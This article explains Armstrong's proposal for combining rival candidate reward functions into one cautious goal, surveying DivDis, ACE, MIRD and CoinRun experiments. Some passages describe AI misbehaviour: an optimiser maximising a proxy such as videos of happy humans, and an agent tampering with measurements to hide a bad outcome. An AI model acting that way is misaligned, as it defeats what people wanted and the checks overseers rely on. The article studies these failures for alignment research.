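# Combining rival extrapolations of human values into one cautious goal

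## Why one set of values can yield several candidate goals

Value extrapolation is the extension of a value from the familiar situations in which people defined it to new ones, where that definition no longer settles the answer. It is a topic in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. An extension can often go in more than one direction, and an AI that takes the wrong one may pursue something nobody wanted. Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, suggested in 2022 that an AI in this position could keep the rival extensions and maximise a cautious combination of them. (In his writings of 2026 he speaks of value generalisation, which is the same thing.)

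His usual example, which he went over with the podcaster Filan (2022), in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, begins with an AI that learns from videos of happy humans. Its builders want it to make humans happy. What it needs from the videos is a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, which the AI then tries to make as large as possible. "Make humans happy" is one rule that fits the videos; call it R1. "Make videos of happy humans" fits them too; call it R2. The two rules part company only on outcomes that the training data do not contain, as a toy scoring shows:

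| Outcome | R1 (happy humans) | R2 (videos of happy humans) |
|---|---|---|
| A happy person on film, as in training | 1 | 1 |
| A sad person on film, as in training | 0 | 0 |
| A happy person whom nobody is filming | 1 | 0 |
| A computer-generated video of a happy person who does not exist | 0 | 1 |

More training videos would only add rows like the top two. As long as the AI can do little beyond filming people, the difference between R1 and R2 hardly matters. But a very powerful AI that maximised R2 could fill the universe with videos and leave no one happy.

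R1 and R2 are both candidates, meaning reward functions that fit the evidence about what people value. R2 is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want that can stop matching it under strong optimisation. In practice there would be far more than two candidates. Armstrong thinks the simplest ones fall roughly into two families, those that score the video feed and those that score the humans who were in front of the camera.

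### How a value comes apart

Armstrong calls the underlying problem model splintering, in which the features used to define a goal break down when the world, or the agent's model of it, changes. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, illustrates it with the word "death". Before the twentieth century people could define death as the heart stopping, which was easy to check and reliably came with permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and have the patient up and about the next day. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Doctors moved to brain death, and if someone learns to rebuild brains the definition will have to change again. According to the primer, all human concepts except mathematical ones are labels for bundles of correlated features,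 so any of these concepts can splinter when the correlations fail.

People's own values can also split this way. Small children learn to be well-behaved, and in a stable society, obeying the rules and doing good are close to the same thing for them. Around early adolescence, they learn that an act can be lawful without being good, or good without being lawful. "Well-behaved" now has two candidate meanings, and they have to work out how to behave. Adults probably made this harder by using the word "good" for the undivided idea.

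Splintering doesn't always leave real doubt about how to extend a concept. A car in a new colour is still a car, and Armstrong told Filan that he sees this trivial case and a revolution in physics as two ends of one continuum. Sometimes an old concept has one obvious counterpart after the change. Temperature has at least two: the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and the way hot and cold feel. Armstrong added that physics may be a misleading example, because its extensions look clear and unique in hindsight, but physicists may have discarded rival extensions along the way.

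Values are also harder to extend than scientific concepts because science can drop a concept that has stopped being useful. Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, points out that physicists refined the idea of heat, while scientists abandoned the idea of a special life force. But "suffering" can't be dropped from the instruction "avoid human suffering" without putting some other concept in its place, however strange the new situation is. Armstrong also claims that unlimited observation and computing power would eventually settle the empirical questions, whereas extending a value involves moral choices that observation doesn't supply. If that is right, a more capable AI with better data could still face several candidate goals and would need some way of acting on them.

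### Picking, asking, combining

One option is to pick a candidate and maximise it. Ordinary machine learning does this by default, since most methods generate only one candidate, and the results are sometimes odd. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the coin that ends each level sits at the far right. When researchers moved the coin, agents trained on the game tended to ignore it and run to the right. Both "reach the coin" and "go right" had fitted the training levels, and training had in effect selected the second.

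Picking the candidate that best fits the evidence won't reliably help either. In the happy-humans case, Armstrong thinks R2 fits best, because the data are videos and R2 is about videos. He expects R1 to fit nearly as well for an AI with a decent model of the world, though he told Filan that this is a strong belief he has not proved.

Armstrong's 2019 essay *When Goodharting is optimal* explains when it is correct to pick one candidate goal and ignore the others. In alignment research, Goodharting means pushing a proxy so hard that it no longer tracks what people wanted from it. In the essay's example, a robot stands between two squares. One candidate rewards each turn it spends on the left square, the other rewards each turn on the right, and the robot's evidence slightly favours the left. The robot maximises the probability-weighted sum of the two by going left and staying there for ever.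 Even someone who cares only about the right square should accept the rule "maximise the likelier one" if they don't know beforehand which candidate the evidence will favour, because shuttling back and forth wastes turns in the middle.

The argument requires the two candidates to start on an equal footing, which they don't in the cases people worry about. A correct statement of human values is probably more complicated than its proxies, so any preference for simple hypotheses will make it look less likely. It may also be harder to score well on, in which case effort will go to whichever candidate is easier. The example also assumes that the hundredth turn on a square is worth as much as the first, which is true of few human values. Armstrong compares a universe that has both friendship and fun with one that has twice the friendship and no fun, which nobody would call an even trade. When he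 made the reward shrink only slightly with each further turn on a square, and gave the robot a mild preference for earlier rewards, the best policy was to keep returning to both squares forever.

A second response is to ask people which candidate they mean, which Armstrong treats as a stopgap for present-day systems. This suits cases where someone knows the answer but the training data failed to convey it, such as whether the goal is happy people or videos of happy people. But an AI may have to act when no one is there to reply, and some questions have no settled answer. People agree on many examples of liberty, but not on what it would require in a society very unlike any that has existed. Armstrong gives a harder case, in which someone engineers a humanoid species whose members strongly want to be slaves but do not enjoy being slaves. Anyone asked what is owed to them could answer, but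 would be making the answer up on the spot, and might well give a different one if the case were described slightly differently.

The remaining option is to act on several candidates at once. An agent in CoinRun could run to the right and collect the coin on the way, which satisfies both readings of its training with little extra effort. Armstrong thinks many conflicts between values are similarly less severe than they look. He told Filan that the worth of the *Mona Lisa* in human lives is undefined for anyone who hasn't worked it out. Several answers are possible, and most of them lead neither to a world without art nor to a world without living people. He also says that no one knows the right balance between liberty and the absence of pain, but that a vast range of balances would give very good worlds. If he is right, an AI can get the weights somewhat wrong and still do well, provided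 it doesn't leave any one candidate almost entirely unsatisfied. The proposal relies heavily on this judgement about what human values are like.

### What "conservative" means here

Armstrong calls a single goal built from several candidates conservative if doing very badly on one candidate is hard to make up for by doing well on another. Suppose that two candidates, R1 and R2, use comparable units and the AI has two plans. The balanced plan scores 10 on each candidate, while the lopsided plan scores 1 on R1 and 60 on R2. Adding the scores favours the lopsided plan, by 61 to 20. Comparing only each plan's lowest score favours the balanced plan, by 10 to 1. This second rule is at the cautious extreme, and there are milder rules between it and the plain sum.

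"Conservative" here has no political meaning, since candidates of any political leaning can go into the mixture. Nor does it mean keeping things as they are, which is how Armstrong uses the word in *Research projects*. He sketches an agent that learns from the typical features of its surroundings how to avoid negative side effects, and he expects the first version to be "far too conservative". For example, an AI surgeon might hurt its patients to keep their pain after an operation at the usual level. In *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, a plan is conservative if it stays close to the training examples. An AI that has gained the ability to fly but still plans to move a box along the ground, as in the examples, has a conservative plan.

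An AI that maximised a conservative combination of R1 and R2 might do neither of these things. The combination is conservative only in how it treats the candidate goals. Armstrong expects the AI to produce an enormous number of videos and a great many happy humans, which could change the world beyond recognition.

Armstrong had objected to this kind of caution a year earlier. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), he defended the Bayesian alternative, which weights each candidate by its probability and maximises the total. He argued that anyone who prefers a conservative rule, such as taking the minimum, needs a good reason to think it would work, and that anyone with such a reason can build it into the weighted total and trade it off against other gains. Diminishing returns seem to be such a reason. If so, a conservative combination is a rough way of writing a known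 fact about human values into the goal, and any particular formula can be judged by how well it captures that fact. Armstrong made only modest claims for conservative combination in 2022, describing it to Filan as "more a placeholder than a full method".

### The procedure and its notation

Write R1, R2, …, Rn for the candidates, and Ri(x) for the number that candidate Ri gives to an outcome x. A policy, written π, is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. Chance affects what follows from a policy, so Ri(π) stands for the score on Ri that the agent can expect if it follows π. The procedure then runs in this order:

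1. Produce the candidates. The AI, or the people who build it, generate several reward functions that fit the evidence and give different scores in the new situation.
2. Put them on a common scale. One candidate might count people in billions and another count videos in trillions. Normalisation means rescaling candidates so that their numbers can be compared. It includes the choice of a zero point for each, the outcome to which that candidate gives the value zero.
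3. Combine them into a single goal R. Armstrong's suggestion of 2022 was the log-sum rule, which maximises R = log(R1) + log(R2) + … + log(Rn). The worst-case rule instead maximises the lowest score that any candidate gives. A variant of it works with regret, the gap between what a policy scores on a candidate and the best score attainable on that candidate, and makes the largest regret as small as possible.
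4. Choose a policy. The agent looks for the π that does best on the combined goal.
5. Revise. New evidence, or a further change in the world, can add candidates and remove others, and the agent goes through the steps again.

Armstrong was unsure whether a working system would follow this order strictly. Engineers find it easier to train a policy directly than to extract a reward function, which is a reason to go straight to behaviour. But two reward functions are easier to combine than two policies, because their numbers can be added, while it is unclear how to combine a policy that outputs "left" with one that outputs "right". He kept the order above because it is the easiest to reason about, and left open which algorithm would work best.

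Franklin and colleagues hold that a system must keep learning from new data while it is in use, because the correlations behind its concepts keep shifting, as they did with the concept of death. Armstrong's plan of August 2026 makes revision part of the decision itself. The AI recognises that its situation differs from its training in a way that bears on what people value, and works out which features of the situation should count. It then reaches a decision and repeats the process to criticise and improve it, with outside feedback where there is any. The 2022 sketch assumed that the AI could recognise such a change. Everything else depends on that ability, because an AI that does not notice the change will keep using the one reward function it already has.

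## How the candidates are produced, and what happens when the right one is missing

A conservative combination needs several candidates, but ordinary machine learning supplies only one. Repeating the training doesn't help much, because neural networks tend to learn simple functions and each new run tends to arrive at the same one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives a medical example. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it, so a classifier trained on these images may learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It will then do badly on untreated patients.

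DivDis trains several predictors together and pushes them to make different predictions. It was designed for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. But a classifier that sorts situations into rewarded and unrewarded ones is a crude reward function, so the same method can produce candidate reward functions.

### Diversify and disambiguate

Suppose the training photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could sort them by animal or by background and get every label right. DivDis needs a second batch of photographs, without labels, from the setting in which the classifier will have to work. This batch should include some cows on sand and camels on grass. The method then has four steps:

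1. Build a neural network with one shared body and several outputs, called heads. Each head is a separate predictor.
2. Train every head to give the correct labels on the labelled photographs.
3. At the same time, train the heads so that their predictions on the unlabelled photographs are statistically independent of one another.
4. Ask a person to label a few of the photographs on which the heads differ most, and keep the head that gets the most of them right.

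Steps 1 to 3 diversify and step 4 disambiguates, so an AI that will combine its candidates can stop after step 3 and keep all the heads.

Step 3 aims at independence because plain disagreement is too easy to achieve. Say the unlabelled batch contains the four combinations of animal and background in equal numbers. An animal head and a background head will agree on half of the photographs, and the output of one gives no clue to the output of the other. Their mutual information, which measures how much one prediction reveals about another, is zero. Now replace the background head with one that outputs the reverse of the animal head on every unlabelled photograph. The two disagree everywhere, yet both depend on the animal, and each output gives away the other completely. Their mutual information is one bit, the highest possible value for two yes-or-no predictions. DivDis minimises

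errors on labelled data + λ1 × (mutual information between heads) + λ2 × (departure from the expected mix of labels)

where λ1 and λ2 are weights that the designer sets. The last term discourages a head from calling every unlabelled photograph a cow.

Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds in which every labelled waterbird was on water and every labelled landbird on land. They scored each method on the combination of bird and background that it handled worst. DivDis with two heads classified 82.4 percent of those pictures correctly, against 34.8 percent for two networks trained independently. Picking the better of the two independent networks raised the figure only to 36.0 percent, because neither had learned to recognise the birds well enough to be a good candidate.

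### Which differences produce a candidate

A photograph of a cow has far more than two features, and the designer chooses the number of heads. Armstrong gave Filan a simpler example, in which each image has one handwritten digit above another. The label is "zero" if both digits are zeros and "one" if both are ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. But the upper left curve of a zero, or any other piece of either digit, would also be enough to sort the images, so there are hundreds of features and hundreds of ways to extend the label.

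The unlabelled images determine which candidates are useful. If many of them show a zero above a one or a one above a zero, the useful candidates are "go by the top digit" and "go by the bottom digit". If the images join the left half of one digit to the right half of another, different features stop occurring together, so different candidates become useful. Armstrong said he learned this from working on image classification, and that the AI's model of the world can serve the same purpose as the unlabelled images.

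An AI therefore has no reason to produce separate candidates for two features that always occur together in what it has seen or imagined. But an AI that learns from videos of happy humans needs both R1 and R2 before it gains the power to satisfy one without the other.

Aligned AI, Armstrong's company, built a test of how few conflicting examples an algorithm needs. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes the happy-faces dataset, in which each labelled photograph shows either a smiling face with the word HAPPY on it or an unsmiling face with the word SAD. The unlabelled photographs also include conflicting examples, which are smiling faces marked SAD and unsmiling faces marked HAPPY. The algorithm must produce two classifiers, one for the word and one for the expression, without being told which unlabelled photographs are the conflicting ones.

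The mix rate is the share of photographs in which the word and the expression conflict. DivDis works best at a mix rate of around 50 percent, where the two are independent. Aligned AI's best reported result was 92.5 percent accuracy at a mix rate of 10 percent, with an average of 90.3 percent over mix rates from 0 to 30 percent. These scores are less impressive than they look, because two classifiers that both read the word would score 75 percent without separating the features, averaging 100 percent on words and 50 percent on expressions. The long-term aim is an algorithm that detects the conflict from a single image, or even from one it has only predicted. Such an algorithm could produce the candidates before the world changes.

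### Disagreeing only where it counts

ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, deals with low mix rates by limiting how much the heads have to disagree. In the version that Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, published, the designer sets a lower bound on the mix rate. The algorithm ranks the unlabelled items by how probable a given disagreement is on the heads' current outputs, for example "cow" from the first head and "camel" from the second. It takes only the top of the ranking, up to the lower bound, and trains the heads as if those disagreements were correct labels. For each chosen item x the training loss is

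−log p1(cow | x) − log p2(camel | x)

where p1 and p2 are the probabilities that the two heads assign. ACE does the same for the opposite disagreement and puts no pressure on the remaining items. The bound starts at zero and rises during training, so the heads begin with the clearest cases.

In an example with 100 unlabelled photographs, half show cows, half are taken on grass, and ten show an animal on the "wrong" background. The correct pair of heads, one for animals and one for backgrounds, disagrees on those ten. D-BAT, the method of *Agree to Disagree* (2022), penalises agreement on every unlabelled item, so it pushes the heads towards 100 disagreements. DivDis pushes them towards independence, which here means 50. ACE with a lower bound of 10 percent requires at least ten, which the correct pair provides. Daniels and colleagues prove more generally that the correct pair reaches the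 lowest possible loss under D-BAT only if the mix rate is 100 percent, and under DivDis only at the one mix rate that makes the two features independent. Under ACE, it does so at any mix rate at or above the bound. With a bound of 30 percent, ACE would force 20 spurious disagreements in this example.

They also ran the methods on a bird dataset in which the labelled examples include a few birds on the wrong background. Both heads received only the bird labels. The table gives the accuracy of the best predictor for each feature, in percent:

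| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound of 50 percent | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |
| ACE, bound of 10 percent | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |

For a conservative combination, the background column matters as much as the first column, because the AI will act on both candidates and doesn't know which of them people care about. It matters little to someone who plans to keep the bird head and discard the other. ACE with the higher bound is well ahead on the background column. With the lower bound, its advantage mostly disappears, and on the worst combination it falls behind DivDis.

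Daniels and colleagues count this sensitivity to the bound as one of the method's two fundamental limitations. They suggest trying many bounds and keeping the highest that doesn't make the validation loss jump, but they knew the true mix rates when they chose how large an increase counts as a jump. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, an independent study from 2023, found that diversification methods in general are highly sensitive to the distribution of the data. The other limitation is that heads can disagree about something irrelevant. Two heads that both recognise cows on the labelled photographs might differ on the brightness of the sky, and then neither head would be a clean candidate for the animal or the background.

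One experiment with ACE resembles the choice between happy humans and videos. A model learns from measurements of what an AI agent did, first in easy cases where the measurements are always accurate, then in harder ones where the agent may have tampered with them to hide a bad outcome. "The outcome was good" and "the measurements look good" both fit the easy cases. On one dataset, ACE separated real successes from faked ones almost as well as the best existing method, and on the other it did much better than the simple baselines. The best method on both datasets looked for signs of tampering in the individual measurements, which ACE did not use. The tests used small language models, with 350 million and one billion parameters.

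### Two candidates in CoinRun

An earlier version of ACE produced candidates for an agent that acts. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) began with a standard agent that had trained in *CoinRun* on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. On new levels with the coin in a random place, it collected the coin 59.13 percent of the time, compared with 55.50 percent for a policy of moving and jumping to the right at random. The standard agent picked up coins that lay in its path. In one level it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in view behind the agent.

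The ACE agent explored 50 of the new levels for 50 time steps each, without any information about rewards there. It used these recordings and its earlier training to produce two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two and collected the coin 65.42 percent of the time. For a second agent, a person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each reward function and chose the one for the coin. This agent trained on that reward function alone and collected the coin 71.70 percent of the time.

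With no human help, the prudent agent gained 9.9 percentage points over the crude policy, about three fifths of what the agent with human help gained. This is fair evidence that having the right candidate in the mixture helps even when nobody identifies it. The prudent agent used a plain average, though, so the result doesn't test the log-sum rule. CoinRun is also an easy case, because it has two obvious candidates, the exploration shows that they differ, and an agent can often satisfy both on one trip.

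### When two sources of evidence conflict

Candidates can also come from separate sources. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants the healthy avocado toast but nearly always eats the cake. An AI that learns from her words becomes confident that she prefers toast, and one that learns from her choices becomes confident that she prefers cake. The standard way to combine the two pieces of evidence is to multiply their likelihoods. But any reward function that makes one piece likely makes the other very unlikely, so all the products are tiny, and converting them into probabilities will probably give meaningless results. At least one of the two inferences about Alice is wrong, and nobody knows which, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the AI to fall back on a broader distribution over reward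 functions.

They describe each reward function by the weights that it puts on features of the world, such as the number of cakes. They assume that the agent maximises expected reward over the distribution, and that it can learn more about the reward later. They want four things from the distribution:

1. *Mixed weights.* Each source may have got some weights wrong, and different ones. The distribution should include every reward function that takes each weight from one source or the other.
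2. *Intermediate trade-offs.* Alice's assistant can book flights that cost 1 dollar and take 9 hours, 2 dollars and 5 hours, 6 dollars and 2 hours, or 9 dollars and 1 hour. One source puts nine times as much weight on an hour as on a dollar, and the other does the reverse. They select the last and the first flight. Equal weights would select the second, and a double weight on time would select the third, so the distribution should cover those trade-offs as well.
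3. *Information about behaviour.* If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most reward functions in the distribution should lead to it too. Otherwise the agent is too unsure to do anything.
4. *Behaviour balance.* Reward functions drawn from the distribution should lead to each source's preferred behaviour about equally often.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), simulates an agent that follows the first source in a random share of runs and the second source in the rest. It then infers a single reward function that would explain the mixed behaviour, and repeats this with other shares to build the distribution. The resulting behaviours always lie between those of the two sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prove that following any reward function in the distribution is no worse, by Alice's true reward, than following the worse of the two sources. MIRD meets the strictest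 form of the third requirement and also meets the fourth, but it fails the first two. A variant called MIRD-IF starts from all the mixed-weight reward functions. It meets the first, second and fourth requirements, but only a weak form of the third.

A small simulated kitchen illustrates the difference. The agent can irreversibly turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. Both sources mildly favour pasta, but one strongly favours cake and the other strongly favours toast. MIRD treats cake and toast as the possibilities to prepare for, so the agent should make dough, which is useful for either. But each source gives zero weight to the other's favourite, and if both zeros are right, Alice wants pasta and the agent should leave the flour alone so that pasta remains possible. The methods that include mixed weights did leave it alone, and the others did not. Krasheninnikov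 and colleagues see a real trade-off between trusting the sources and guarding against their mistakes, because the agent should do opposite things in the same kitchen, with the same inputs, depending on which concern comes first.

In another run, the first source rewarded only cake and the second only toast, and in some trials the reward for cake was much smaller. The two versions of MIRD were the least likely to let toast overwhelm cake, though the agent occasionally did nothing. These tests used a tiny world and simple reward functions, but the pasta case shows that recombining parts of the sources' candidates can recover one that neither source proposed.

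### Values that no candidate represents

Recombination can only use features that some source already has. If neither of Alice's sources has a feature for her nut allergy, no mixture of their weights will protect her from the almond cake.

The same goes for the combining rule. Suppose an AI has a candidate for happy humans and one for videos of happy humans, but none for freedom. Its first plan scores 10 on each candidate and leaves people free. Its second plan keeps everyone contented and on camera in permanent confinement, and scores 11 on each. The sum favours the second plan by 22 to 20, the product by 121 to 100, and the lowest score by 11 to 10. Any rule that prefers higher scores on all candidates will choose confinement. Conservative rules guard against sacrificing one candidate to another, and here the loss falls on something outside the list. (An error that all the candidates share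 does similar damage.)

One remedy is to produce more candidates. In a toy problem with points on a plane, Lee and colleagues gave DivDis 20 heads, which together covered the range of straight boundaries that fitted the labelled points. There are far more ways to extrapolate human values, however, and a longer list of candidates creates its own problem.

### How much weight the right candidate gets

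When Armstrong set out the case of the happy humans and the videos in January 2022, a reader objected that it might work with two hypotheses but not in a realistic model of the world, which would allow exponentially many hypotheses and put exponentially small weight on happy humans. The happy-faces photographs show how the number of hypotheses grows. The labelled data settle two of the four combinations of word and expression. Each of the other two could count as happy or sad, so there are four ways to complete the rule, including odd ones such as "happy unless both word and face are sad". Each further kind of ambiguous image doubles the number, so ten kinds in total give 1,024 ways.

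Another reader replied that the happy-humans hypothesis also has exponentially many variants, and that the total weight of all the hypotheses whose fulfilment would make people happy might be enough for the AI to bring about a fair amount of happiness. The first reader agreed, but only for details that don't affect anyone's happiness. If a reward function also has to specify one of two colours for the humans' curtains, the numbers of good and bad candidates both double, so the share of good ones doesn't change. Relevant details do reduce that share. If a candidate has to get ten yes-or-no questions right to make people happy, and all combinations of answers have equal weight, then one candidate in 1,024 is good. With 20 questions, fewer than one in a million are. The first reader added that even irrelevant details can do harm, because they spread the training data more thinly and let more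 wrong hypotheses fit.

I think the rejoinder is correct as arithmetic, but it depends on giving every combination the same weight.

 Evidence about values doesn't come in that form, and a designer has to decide how to count.

Take one good candidate and 99 slight variants of the video goal, which differ over the resolution or the length of the videos. With equal weights, the good candidate has 1 percent of the total. In the log-sum rule the 99 variants act almost like a single candidate counted 99 times:

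log(R1) + 99 × log(R2)

How much that reduces R1's share of resources depends on how the rule converts weight into shares. Copying a candidate doesn't cause this problem under the worst-case rule, because it leaves the lowest score unchanged.

The obvious repair is to group near-duplicates and give each group one vote. The good candidate's weight then rises from 1 percent to 50 percent if all 99 variants form one group, but only to 10 percent if they form nine, so the result depends on what counts as a duplicate. Lee and colleagues treat two classifiers as the same if they give the same output on every item in the unlabelled data. Applying that test to familiar data would group the good candidate with the video variants, because happy humans and videos of happy humans get the same scores in every filmed scene. The comparison therefore has to cover the new outcomes that the AI could bring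 about. The video variants will differ a little among themselves on those outcomes, so an exact match is too strict and someone has to choose a tolerance.

Candidates could be grouped by what they would lead an agent to do, in line with behaviour balance, the fourth requirement of Krasheninnikov and colleagues. All 99 variants lead the agent to mass-produce videos, so they would share one vote. This is probably the better test, but its groupings hold only for a particular environment. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in one environment may lead to different behaviour in another. The groups would then need redrawing.

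Weighting candidates by probability avoids the duplicate problem in principle, because splitting a hypothesis into 99 versions also splits its probability. But the training data fit both families, so the probabilities depend largely on what the AI assumed beforehand, which is usually that simpler hypotheses are more likely. Suppose each extra bit in a candidate's description halves its weight. If the basic video goal has weight 1 and its 98 variants each take seven more bits, the variants add only about 0.77 to the video family's weight. But if the happy-humans goal takes ten more bits than the basic video goal, its weight is 1/1,024, which is roughly 0.06 percent of the total, compared with 1 percent under equal weights. If it takes only two more bits, its share is about 12 percent.

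Armstrong believes, without proof, that the gap is small. As support, he told Filan that the videos are much easier to fit to real people being happy than to stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. He also said that theoretical and experimental results on this point would be very valuable and could make the alignment problem look either easier or harder.

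## Adding the logarithms of the candidates

In the simplest case, the log-sum rule gives each candidate a share of the resources equal to its share of the weight. Suppose an AI has one unit of resources. It spends a share x on happy humans and the remaining 1 − x on videos of happy humans, and each score is proportional to the spending:

R1 = a·x

R2 = b·(1 − x)

Here a and b are the scores that one full unit of resources would buy, and both are positive. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the combined goal is

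log(R1) + log(R2) = log(a) + log(b) + log(x) + log(1 − x)

The first two terms are the same for every x, so they don't affect the choice. The slope of the sum of the other two is 1/x − 1/(1 − x), which is positive when x is below 1/2, zero at 1/2 and negative above it. The best split is therefore half and half, for any positive a and b.

By contrast, the plain sum with a = 1 and b = 1000 is 1000 − 999x, which is highest when x is zero and the humans get nothing. The table compares five ways of dividing the resources. It shows the product of the scores instead of the sum of their logarithms because both rank the options the same way.

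| Share to humans | R1 | R2 | Plain sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1000 | 1000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 900 | 900.1 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 500 | 500.5 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 100 | 100.9 | 90 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If R1 has weight p and R2 has weight 1 − p, the part that depends on x becomes p·log(x) + (1 − p)·log(1 − x). Its slope is zero when p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x), which means x = p. With more than two candidates, each likewise gets a share equal to its fraction of the total weight.

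One good candidate alongside 99 variants of the video goal gets 1 percent of the resources. Whether that is a disaster depends on the total. If an AI had the Milky Way at its disposal, with about 100 billion stars, 1 percent would be a billion stars, and a weight of one in a million would still leave 100,000. But if a good candidate has to get 40 independent yes-or-no questions right, and all combinations of answers have equal weight, its share falls to about a tenth of one star. The log-sum rule can therefore work with a low weight, but not with one that shrinks exponentially as the number of questions grows.

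### Diminishing returns

The even split comes from the slope of the logarithm, which is 1/R. Raising a score from 1 to 2 adds 0.69 to the combined goal, while raising it from 100 to 101 adds 0.01. Every doubling of a score adds the same amount. The slope is also why a and b drop out. An AI that can make videos a thousand times as easily as it can make happy humans will soon have a thousand times as many videos, and each further video will then add a thousandth as much to the goal as another happy human.

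Constant factors in the scores cancel out, but differences in how the scores grow do not. If R1 grows only with the square root of x, the resources spent on it, then log(R1) is half of log(x) plus a constant. Happy humans then effectively have half the weight of videos, so they get a third of the resources.

Armstrong's argument for diminishing returns is older than the log-sum rule. In January 2022 he asked only for a suitable diminishing return on every candidate, without naming a function. He offered the sum of logarithms in a later post, as one example of a conservative mix. The argument itself is in *When Goodharting is optimal*, which ends with four conditions under which people need not unduly fear an AI that optimises uncertain goals:

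1. The AI maximises the probability-weighted total of the candidates, and not just the likeliest one.
2. An ideal reward function is among the candidates, with no penalty on its probability.
3. The candidates are on a common scale.
4. If the ideal values have diminishing returns, the AI's learning process takes this into account.

The third condition matters more as the list of candidates grows. Armstrong compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Among a thousand candidates, a few will happen to be very easy to score highly on. A plain sum gives nearly all the resources to those few, provided they aren't too unlikely. The log-sum rule removes this advantage when scores are proportional to resources. It can't add a missing candidate, though, and Armstrong thinks the second condition is the hardest to ensure.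 At most, the rule gives an unlikely candidate a small share where the plain sum would probably give it nothing.

The fourth condition matters because few human values keep growing in proportion to the amount of what is valued, as Armstrong's comparison of friendship and fun suggested. He expects that if two small changes to the world cancel out, making both a million times over would typically leave the world much worse.

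In Armstrong's 2019 example, a robot moved between a left and a right square, and its rewards diminished much more slowly than they would under the log-sum rule. After n turns on a square, the reward for the next turn there was 1/(log(n) + 1) of the original. After a million turns, that is still about 1/15, compared with about a millionth under the log-sum rule. Armstrong showed that the robot keeps returning to both squares, but it need not divide its time evenly. If the robot is 60 percent confident in the left square, and we ignore discounting and the cost of walking, it will have spent about 1.6 billion turns on the left by the time it has spent a million on the right. Under the log-sum rule, it would spend 40 percent of its turns on the right.

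A reader of the essay commented that the exact rate at which returns diminish may be hard to infer, and that a wrong rate could bring back a milder form of the original problem. Averaging over several possible rates may not help, because the candidates whose returns diminish slowly will probably dominate the average. Suppose the AI maximises log(R1) + √R2, with R1 = x and R2 = 1,000,000·(1 − x). Both terms have diminishing returns, but the humans get only about 0.2 percent of the resources. Armstrong replied that candidates with slowly diminishing returns should be rescaled so that they don't dominate. The log-sum rule avoids the imbalance by applying the same function to every candidate, whether or not that function describes what people value.

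### The same formula as a Bayesian average

The weighted log-sum can also be read as an ordinary expected value. If people care about log(R1) with probability p and about log(R2) with probability 1 − p, then the expected value of an outcome is

p·log(R1) + (1 − p)·log(R2)

This is the rule from the start of the section, so someone who accepts that returns diminish logarithmically can use it without giving up the Bayesian approach that Armstrong defended in 2021. In an earlier essay, *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, he had already argued that maximising expected utility can work well with imperfect proxies, as long as the calculation includes all our uncertainty and knowledge.

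*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a reply to Armstrong, disputes that this is enough. It withdraws its author's earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning at least removes regressional Goodhart, the error that comes from picking the option with the highest estimate, which favours overestimated options. For the log-sum rule, the dispute matters most when the weights are guesses. The formula is a correct expected value only if the probabilities are sound and the logarithm is the right curve, and an AI that has just met a new situation has little evidence for either.

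The logarithm does provide some protection against small errors. When the candidates are linear and equally easy to satisfy, changing p from 0.499 to 0.501 moves all the resources from one candidate to the other under a plain weighted sum, but only 0.2 percent of them under the log-sum rule.

The AI may also be able to learn more before it acts. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that *When Goodharting is optimal* assumes it can't. He wrote that if the AI can gather information about the true reward, maximising today's most likely or expected reward is almost always worse than learning more first. Dividing the resources by today's weights has the same problem. An AI that could find out next year whether people want happy humans or videos should not spend half its resources on videos this year.

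### How large a loss the rule accepts

The even split makes the log-sum rule look more cautious than it is. Suppose an AI can choose only between two options, with scores on R1 and R2 of

- A: (100, 0.1)
- B: (1, 1)

In base 10, the logarithms of A's scores add up to 2 − 1 = 1, and those of B's add up to 0 + 0 = 0. The log-sum rule therefore picks A, although a rule based only on the lowest score would pick B. A's second score is a tenth of B's, but its first is a hundred times B's. Under the log-sum rule, any gain of more than tenfold on one candidate outweighs a tenfold loss on another.

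Under the plain sum, a much smaller gain would be enough to offset the loss. With the second score at 0.1, the plain sum ranks A higher once the first score is above 1.9, while the log-sum rule does so only above 10. If the second score were 0.001, the thresholds would be 1.999 and 1,000. So as the loss gets worse, the gain needed to offset it grows sharply under the log-sum rule but hardly changes under the plain sum.

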